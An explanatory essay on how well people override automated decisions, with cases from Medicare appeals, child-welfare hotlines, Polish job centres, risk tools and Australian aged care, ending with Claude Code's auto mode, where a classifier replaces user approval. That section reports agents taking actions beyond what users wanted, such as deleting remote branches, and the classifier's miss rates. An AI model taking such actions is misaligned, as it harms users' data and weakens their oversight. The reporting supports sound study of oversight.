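A nursing home resident who wins an appeal to continue a stay may have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, reports that the head of one nursing home chain said he had helped residents appeal up to 12 times, and that they won every time.

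An insurer that loses an appeal has to know why it lost to prevent similar refusals. The inspector general's 2022 review found that some insurers applied criteria stricter than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. If such a rule led to the reversal, the insurer should change it and reopen other refusals based on it. The review also found that some insurers requested more documents when the file already contained enough evidence. Those insurers should find out why their reviewers or software overlooked it. If the doctor supplied something new on appeal, the original refusal may have been reasonable, and a clearer request for documents might be enough.

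A reader cannot tell these cases apart if the record contains only the word "reversed". The organisation also needs to record the rule or software version behind the decision, the reason for the reversal, and who handled the case. Someone then has to compare the reversals and have the authority to change the rule and reopen decisions that nobody appealed.

Even simple comparisons can show an auditor where to start looking. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024. One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of them, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of its refusals that people appealed. Insurers and contractors refused 40 per cent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else.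 That gap does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because the nursing home residents may have had different medical needs.

The inspector general wants the Medicare agency to collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. The agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail by plan and service, and expects to require that detail from all plans in 2027. KFF expects the results to take several more years.

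## How often staff override a machine, and whether they are right to

Few people appeal, so most wrong decisions stand unless staff change them. Researchers can rarely measure how well staff do this, because an agency that knew which of the machine's answers were wrong would normally have corrected them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a chance to measure it.

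### The hotline that showed the wrong scores

Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on government records such as the family's welfare and criminal history. It estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call, and displayed the highest score. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

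Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores from corrected data and could compare the score the worker saw on each call with the corrected one. The two were usually the same or close. The study covers 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required the county to investigate, and its data end in December 2017.

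Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, families shown the same score would have been equally likely to face an investigation, whatever their correct scores. The investigations suggest that workers chose well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

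Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases the tool had marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken marks. Below the highest range, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones.

A correct score is only what the tool would have displayed with the right data, so it can still be wrong about a child. Some records had also changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores. The results don't prove that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores they saw. Workers may have relied mainly on the call and the family's records, which would have produced a similar pattern.

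They did not ignore the tool, however. After its launch they investigated 71 per cent of the cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58 per cent before. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. The rate for these high-risk cases was roughly the same even when the tool had displayed a low score, so the displayed score cannot explain the whole increase.

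### Polish job centres and Catalan prisons

Staff at Polish job centres hardly ever changed the profile that software assigned to an unemployed person. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third were put in the third profile, which gave access to almost nothing, and they could not appeal.

A counsellor could change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases in the system's early period, and that the rate stayed below 4 per cent. Counsellors knew they had the option, since 49.3 per cent had used it at least once. But they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it registered every change. They were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people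 for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

Staff rarely overrode the system, but in an official evaluation reported in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 per cent said it was useless in their everyday work.

The rate also leaves out what counsellors did before the computer produced a profile. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 profiling questions. The question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said she chose "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another tactic was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

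The counsellors had recognised an edge case, but with the first tactic they recorded it as an ordinary one, so the ministry could not have learned from the data that its list was incomplete. The second tactic shut the person out of most help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, conclude that these hidden workarounds partly explain why staff who were critical of the algorithm so seldom openly corrected it. The system ended because campaigners got the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the system in 2018.

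Prison staff in Catalonia also seem to agree nearly all the time with RisCanvi, a risk tool they use when considering prisoners for temporary leave or parole. Psychologists, social workers and others enter the data, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level is right. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimates that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases. His figure is not a published count. Euronews (2024) cites an audit that found RisCanvi directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

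A 2014 official report on an earlier version of RisCanvi found that 77 per cent of the prisoners who later reoffended had been rated medium or high risk. But more than four in five of the people with those ratings did not reoffend. Someone with a real one-in-five risk will usually not reoffend, so this does not show that validators were approving ratings that were mostly wrong. To judge the validators, we would need to know what happened to the people whose ratings they changed, and nobody seems to have published that.

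Agreeing with the tool may often be sensible. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on members of the public, students and professionals, and found that it made their predictions more accurate.

### American probation officers and judges

Federal probation officers in the United States overrode their risk assessment tool more often, and the results were worse. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. The tool placed each person in one of four risk levels, which determined how closely officers supervised them. Officers changed the level for 10.6 per cent of people, and about 99 per cent of those changes were upward.

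Cohen and colleagues then checked whether police arrested each person again within two years. They used a measure called the AUC to compare how well the original and changed risk levels predicted these arrests. If we pick one person who was arrested again and one who was not, the AUC is the chance that the first had the higher risk level, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

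| Reason for the override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

More than half of the overrides applied a policy, such as one that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to a higher level. Officers put nearly all of that group in the highest level, so the levels barely distinguished between them. This caused most of the harm from overrides, and the courts have since changed the practice.

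Overrides based on an officer's own judgement also made predictions slightly worse, though these were the ones that should have caught unusual people. Officers most often gave substance abuse as their reason, which the tool had already counted.

Another possible explanation is that some officers rightly saw a danger and closer supervision prevented a crime, in which case the data would count the override as a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the group's overall arrest rate was 15 per cent under both sets of levels. But both sets cover the same people, so the rate had to be the same and cannot show whether supervision prevented crimes. Smaller studies they review from Canada and Ohio also found that overrides generally made predictions worse, though the difference in Ohio was not statistically significant.

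Bail judges are harder to assess because researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime or misses his court date, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a method for estimating accuracy despite this gap and applies it to judges in one US city, using data from October 2016 onwards. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A court that banned overrides would probably make better decisions on average, but would lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides.

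*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 randomised trial, found that a judge's decisions about cash bail were no more accurate with a risk tool's recommendations than without them. But replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most judges' overrides are worse than the algorithm, because a judge and a tool can differ in accuracy only in the cases where they disagree. The courts, tools and measures of accuracy were different, which may explain the conflict.

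Kentucky judges adjusted to a tool's recommendations but then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research and conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often.

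### Reviewing the output of newer AI systems

A language model can give reasons as well as a score, which may help a reviewer find a mistake or discourage her from looking for one. De-Arteaga and colleagues anticipated this problem at the hotline, where the tool showed only a number. If it had also shown the data behind the number, workers might have found the fault, or they might equally have trusted what they saw and stopped opening the original records.

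*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias by how often participants making parole decisions agreed with the AI's recommendations. Researchers cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones by an agreement rate alone, or by an override rate alone, so they have to count agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of ways to oversee AI output. In one, people could question an AI system freely. The paper treats confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as an obstacle to this kind of oversight. A reviewer who discusses a file with a chatbot may become more confident without checking anything.

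Recruiters already use AI to help decide whom to contact or interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that AI-written reasons can make an unsupported judgement look authoritative. It recommends comparing four arrangements: a recruiter working alone, one who sees the AI's prediction, one who also sees reasons linked to evidence, and a system that passes some cases to a person or asks for more information. It also recommends recording how long people take, how often they correct the AI and how serious the remaining errors are. Until more experiments do this, there is little basis for saying that people check a language model's decisions about individuals better or worse than they checked older tools.

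### Why some reviewers do better

The hotline workers heard the call and could open the family's records, so despite the fault they could see a history that the tool had counted as zero. Extra information like this helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also know things that never reach the algorithm, but may be swayed by irrelevant factors, such as a defendant's manner or their own tiredness.

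The kind of mistake the machine has made also matters. A worker can check today whether a record is missing, but a probation officer who thinks a risk score is too low is making a rival forecast, which nobody can check for two years. Statistical tools have generally been better than people at such forecasts. The fruit picker's case in the Robodebt example is more like those of the hotline families, because a payslip would show that her averaged income was wrong.

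Time also seems to matter, although none of these studies varied it separately. A Polish counsellor with about five minutes for 24 questions had little chance to find out that the standard answers did not fit, let alone write a justification.

Making it harder to disagree probably reduces overrides, but it doesn't reliably remove the bad ones. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to close cases marked as mandatory, but still closed a third of them. Probation officers needed approval for every override and had to write a full justification when they relied on their own judgement, yet their changes made predictions worse. Michigan's consultants had also recommended requiring a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS. A more useful rule might require reviewers to name the fact the machine missed or got wrong. An officer who wrote "substance abuse" could then see that the tool had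 already counted it.

Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that bail judges see their mistakes when they release someone and something goes wrong, but not when they jail someone harmless. This gives judges a reason to be too strict, and might help explain why nearly all the probation overrides were upward.

A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. The results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed if the decision turned out badly.

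Public scrutiny is a poor substitute for feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Improving a machine can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. The hotline study does not show how workers would have handled very rare errors, because the fault affected many calls.

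### Are people poor checkers, or poorly equipped ones?

Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms fits the probation data and most of the bail judges. But it doesn't by itself explain why hotline workers investigated families with understated scores about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. The workers may have been doing their old job and paying limited attention to the tool, but even then, their independent look at the file protected some children from the machine's mistake. The success of the best tenth of bail judges is also hard to dismiss, unless it was a statistical accident.

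The opposite view is that people check well if they have what they need. *How Context Matters*, based on the Polish case, argues that research has concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected the influence of policy, organisation, professional practice and technology. This view explains the Polish case well, but it explains the probation officers' results less well, because they could investigate a person's circumstances and had a supervisor to review their reasons. Although its defenders can point to the lack of feedback and the policy on sex offences, the overrides based on officers' own judgement also made predictions worse. Even the well-equipped hotline workers left most of the mistaken mandatory marks in place.

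The evidence suggests that staff can often correct a machine's factual error if they can see the right information, but they seldom improve on its forecast when its facts are right. An agency that wants staff to catch unusual cases should therefore give them the original records and time to read them, and should be wary of letting them adjust risk scores on instinct.

The ability to override a machine correctly may depend on a skill that automation erodes. The hotline workers had learned to judge calls before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired afterwards would do as well. In 1983, Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators.

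## Australian aged care assessments after staff lost the power to override, 2025 to 2026

Australia's aged care assessors can spend up to three hours on a person with complex needs, far longer than the Polish job counsellors had. But since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, the government has not let them change the computer's decision about how much ongoing help an older person gets at home. On the same day, a programme called Support at Home began paying for services such as physiotherapy and personal care. Staff in the earlier cases often failed to notice a wrong decision or had no time to correct it, but these assessors have to accept a wrong decision even if they notice it.

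### How an interview becomes a funding level

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain much of the process. Officials gave more detail at a Senate hearing, which The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. The main steps are:

1. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It includes 11 clinical tests, which the assessor uses as needed. About 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone.
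2. The assessor runs the algorithms. One sets the classification, which fixes the person's funding, and another sets the priority category, which affects how long they wait for it.
3. An assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.
4. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the funding.
5. The person has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to review it.

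The classification algorithm uses what the person can do, how well their needs are already met, and any "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others like it. Suppose two widowers both need help to shower, but one has a daughter who comes every morning and the other has nobody. The algorithm can treat them differently because the questionnaire records the help they get.

Now suppose that the daughter is moving overseas next month. If no question covers this, the assessor can only type it into a free-text box, which the algorithm does not use. Officials told the Senate that the notes still help the assessor write the support plan. But the plan has to fit a funding level that does not account for the move, which is the widower's most unusual circumstance.

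### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the assessment tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. Officials said that in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove that power. The department's May 2025 guidance still let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. The department planned to publish the new rule on 31 October, the day before it took effect, and prepared a script for phoning the organisations that employ assessors. According to the script, if the tool put someone at level 5 of Support at Home, the assessor had to accept that level.

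The override button stayed in the software because assessors may still use it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care. The software prompts anyone who uses the button to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from the first day and raise improper use with assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

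The department could have learned from an assessor's typed reason what the algorithm had missed, but under this plan the reason would mainly have shown that the assessor had broken the rule. Officials at the Senate hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results. Allowing staff to override an algorithm at least gives an agency a record of their disagreements with it.

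### The government's reasons

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that under the old programme people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors placed 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages at the highest of four levels, but up to 60 per cent in some parts of the country. That gap is probably too large to be explained by some regions having frailer residents. An algorithm gives the same answer whenever assessors enter the same facts, which protects people whose assessor might have been less generous.

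The government also wanted to control costs. Recipients of the old packages had left $4 billion unspent, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed. HelloCare (2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said this money could now go to people in genuine need. This argument is weaker than the one about consistency, because people may also leave money unspent when no local provider has staff available.

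The poor record of American overrides gives some support to the government's decision to remove the override power. But an assessor who knows that a carer is about to leave has information the algorithm lacks, and is not just disagreeing with its forecast.

### What clinicians and assessors objected to

On 1 April 2026 the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, which represents specialists in the care of older people, wrote to ministers that the tool took too little account of frailty, the leading predictor of hospital admission and death in old age. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, the society also said the tool missed early nutritional risks and did not screen properly for elder abuse. If the society is right, the tool may be wrong about a large group of patients, not only a few unusual ones.

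Motor neurone disease is a clearer edge case. It destroys the nerve cells that control movement, so a person who can walk at the assessment may be unable to a few months later. The tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of such cases, and on 3 June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. That helped an identifiable group, but the general rule still applies to people with other fast-moving illnesses.

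John Wilson was 91 when he fell ill with sepsis in September 2025. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* reports that he was a low priority under the new system and died before he received any government money for care. His daughter, Lynne Meehan, had worked in intensive care for 28 years and still found the system very difficult to deal with. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, and says the algorithm had treated a ten-month wait as acceptable. The reports do not establish that earlier care would have saved him, but the case shows why priority matters as well as funding, since people can die before their funding arrives.

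Pugh acknowledged that some assessors had complained, and said their most common complaint was less about the results than about being unable to change them. The two complaints are hard to separate, because an assessor who agreed with every result would have little reason to want an override. HelloCare reports that some assessors resigned because they did not want to approve decisions they thought harmful. Lynda Henderson, who sat on the working group that helped design the tool, said the group had meant it to take assessors' notes and adjustments into account.

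### What the department had tested

The department told assessors that it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, collected in a trial that began in April 2023. After collecting the data, it hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to check whether they were good enough. In its review, which is among the released papers, Taylor Fry considered a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

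Taylor Fry also wrote that its opinion took into account the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. The trial data therefore cannot settle the question assessors were asking in October 2025.

The trial also produced little data from the scales for incontinence and depression, which assessors used in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, or fewer than about 660 each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not need those tests. That is reasonable, but the department still had few examples of people who did.

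The department later adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, far more data than it had before. But nobody had compared the algorithm's results with independent clinicians' assessments of the same older people. David Pocock, an independent senator, raised this in June 2026, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

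### What happened to the review requests

The department received 989 requests for review between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June it had finalised 606 of the new requests. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives the outcomes, but they do not add up to the total.

| Review requests since November 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
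| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| All requests | 989 |

Reviewers are known to have decided 224 requests on their merits and to have changed the decision in 132 of them, or 59 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent, depending on how many of the 65 unexplained cases ended in a changed decision. Changed decisions make up 22 per cent of all finalised requests, including those that were withdrawn or ineligible. That figure is a poor measure of whether the decisions were right, because it includes hundreds of cases in which nobody ruled on the decision.

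Earlier figures showed very few successful reviews, partly because most requests were still undecided. The Nationals' *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out*, a statement by an opposition party, says that only 5 of 678 requests had succeeded by 24 February 2026, compared with 36 per cent of reviews in a period before the change. The department had finalised only 181 requests when the total reached about 800, so it can't have decided most of the 678 by that date. It changed 24 of those 181 decisions (13 per cent) and 108 of the next 425 it finalised (25 per cent). The rate may have risen because withdrawn and ineligible requests were quicker to close.

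The outcomes also don't show what went wrong in the 132 cases. If reviewers have to apply the same classification rules as delegates, they can reach a different level only by finding that an answer in the questionnaire was wrong or out of date. Most of the reversals would then be corrections to those answers. A person whose answers were all accurate but whose situation the rules did not account for would be among the 92 who lost, or would never have applied.

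Rae and Pugh both defended the tool by citing the small number of review requests. Pugh told senators that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since 1 November and only 0.5 per cent of people had asked for a review. That is a share of everyone assessed, including people who were satisfied, so it is not comparable with the share of accused people who appealed in Michigan. It is also weak evidence of accuracy. The 132 decisions changed on review were 0.06 per cent of all assessments. If just 1 per cent of the results had been wrong, about 2,100 people would have been affected, and reviews would have corrected the results for roughly one in sixteen of them. A frail person has 28 days to request a review and may wait up to 90 days for a decision.

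### How much of the rise comes from the new programme

Requests rose almost sixfold even though the newer count covers seven months instead of twelve, so the monthly number was about ten times as high. Assessors also did more assessments per month, so the fairest comparison is requests per assessment. There have been about 4.7 requests for every 1,000 assessments since November, compared with at most 0.85 per 1,000 in 2024–25, when there were 170 requests and at least 200,000 assessments. Requests were at least five times as common per assessment as before, and the extra assessments explain almost none of that increase.

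The new programme may explain much more. It has eight ongoing funding levels where the old one had four, so the same level number can mean less help. In the campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the organiser writes that a partner with a brain tumour went from level 3 of four to level 3 of eight after a reassessment and received only a fraction of the former support. New rules on what people pay towards their care have also made money a more pressing concern. The 102 requests without legal standing suggest that many people were unsure what they could challenge. Others learned from months of news coverage that a review was possible.

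Removing the override could have increased requests for review even if the algorithm was as accurate as the assessors it replaced. Previously, an assessor who thought a result was wrong could adjust it before the older person heard about it. Now the disagreement can be settled only if that person applies for a review.

The government's official statistics, on GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care* page, stop at June 2025, before the change. Later data would make it possible to compare the share of people at each level before and after the change, though this would not give an error rate.

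### The Senate votes for an override

In June 2026 Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Critics chose these examples because the results were wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but they could show which facts the tool tends to miss.

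The government first offered a narrower change. From June, assessors could correct an error in a finished assessment, and if the corrected version produced a different level, their manager would choose between the two. HelloCare says that until then a person's only remedy for a wrong answer was a formal review. The department's papers from October 2025 describe a correction that delegates could request within 42 days, so either that route did not work in practice or it covered fewer errors. The change does not help people like the widower, whose answers are all correct. Because assessors can change the answers but not the result, a worried assessor also has a reason to look for an answer she can change, much as the Polish counsellors found workarounds.

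The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with support from the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill must also pass the House of Representatives to become law, and the petition says the government is blocking it there. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that Rae promised the government would introduce its own mechanism.

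Aged Care Insite describes the override as a power to correct results that understate a person's needs or priority. If assessors can only raise a result, spending will rise and the old differences between regions may partly return. The bill's supporters can reply that assessors have little reason to argue for less care, and that the government could limit these effects by comparing how often each organisation overrides the tool.

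### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose predecessor's 2017 report had helped ministers defend Robodebt, began examining complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported at the time that the inquiry would not cover the algorithm. The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, was much more critical than the 2017 one. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main finding, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them.

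The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025, an official had written that the algorithm was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. The official also noted that the published rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but left out the third, the equations for compounding factors. Both descriptions are fair, because the equations are ordinary statistical ones that an expert could follow, but nobody outside the department could check a result without them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

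His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, or how often they were wrong. But he recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The recommendation does not depend on a known error rate, because even a very accurate rule will sometimes be applied to a case it was not written for. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases.

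A Senate committee inquiring into Support at Home reached a similar conclusion a month later. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) had listed flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that were too often speeding up people's decline. The committee's interim report recommends letting clinicians override the algorithm and reviewing what people pay for their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee wants the law changed immediately, but reasonably objects that an override would not fix the software's faults.

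The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much it helps will depend on who can start a review and whether the reviewer may depart from the algorithm's result. If only the older person can apply, an assessor who notices a problem will still have to rely on that person to do so. The government has also ordered an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

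### Disability budgets and New Zealand benefits

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled Australians, is also moving to stop staff from overriding automated decisions. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes planning tools that will generate a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. Under this design, staff cannot amend the budget, and a tribunal that disagrees with it can only send the case back.

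The tribunal can help when an assessor got a fact wrong, but it has no direct way to help when the facts are right and the formula does not suit the person's circumstances. For example, if the tool gives someone $40,000 a year and the tribunal thinks she needs $60,000, the tribunal returns the case for another assessment. If the second assessor records the same facts, the tool will produce $40,000 again. In Robodebt cases, by contrast, tribunal members could set aside the debt themselves.

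A wider bill to reform the NDIS was before the Senate in mid-August 2026, with the opposition's support. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the Senate was expected to pass it that week, and that the May budget had forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. Savings on that scale give the government a reason to prefer budgets that neither staff nor a tribunal can raise.

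In 2026, New Zealand's benefit reviews stopped one payment for thousands of people because it was missing from a list of exemptions. Letting staff override individual cases would have been a slow remedy, since every case had the same fault and adding the payment to the list could prevent more. An omission that affects thousands of people in the same way is also easier to spot than a bad result for one man whose daughter is moving overseas. The assessor in his living room may be the only person who knows the result is wrong.

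## Coding agents that act without asking by default, 2026

Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, who lost the power to overrule a computer's decision, programmers who use Claude Code can still overrule it. But since August 2026 the software no longer routinely asks for their approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited direction. If a programmer asks it to fix a fault, it reads her files, edits the code and runs commands on her computer. A bad command can wipe a database, and she may see no sign of that in the code she gets back.

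### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, takes over from the user the job of checking actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that recent versions start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

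Not every action reaches the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026 when the feature was optional, describes three levels:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check because it changes nothing. Users can also set rules that let particular commands through.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead too, since the user can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
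3. The classifier checks everything else, including most commands. It reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or shuts down if it is running where there is nobody to ask. A few actions, such as deleting critical folders or using a tool the user has marked "ask", need the user's approval in every normal mode. Users can also switch back to manual approval at any time, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

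The classifier has particular trouble judging what the user agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent starts deleting branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Deleting a branch is an ordinary command, and whether it is a mistake here depends on what she meant.

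Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding a slower second check cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent.

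### How people answered the prompts

Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this could mean that the agent was nearly always right or that people were not reading the prompts. The new default added a check for the many users who had already given up on reviewing. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

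Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

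Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much they used agents.

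The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

### The test with 1,053 people

To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

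The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also published the two counts of commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

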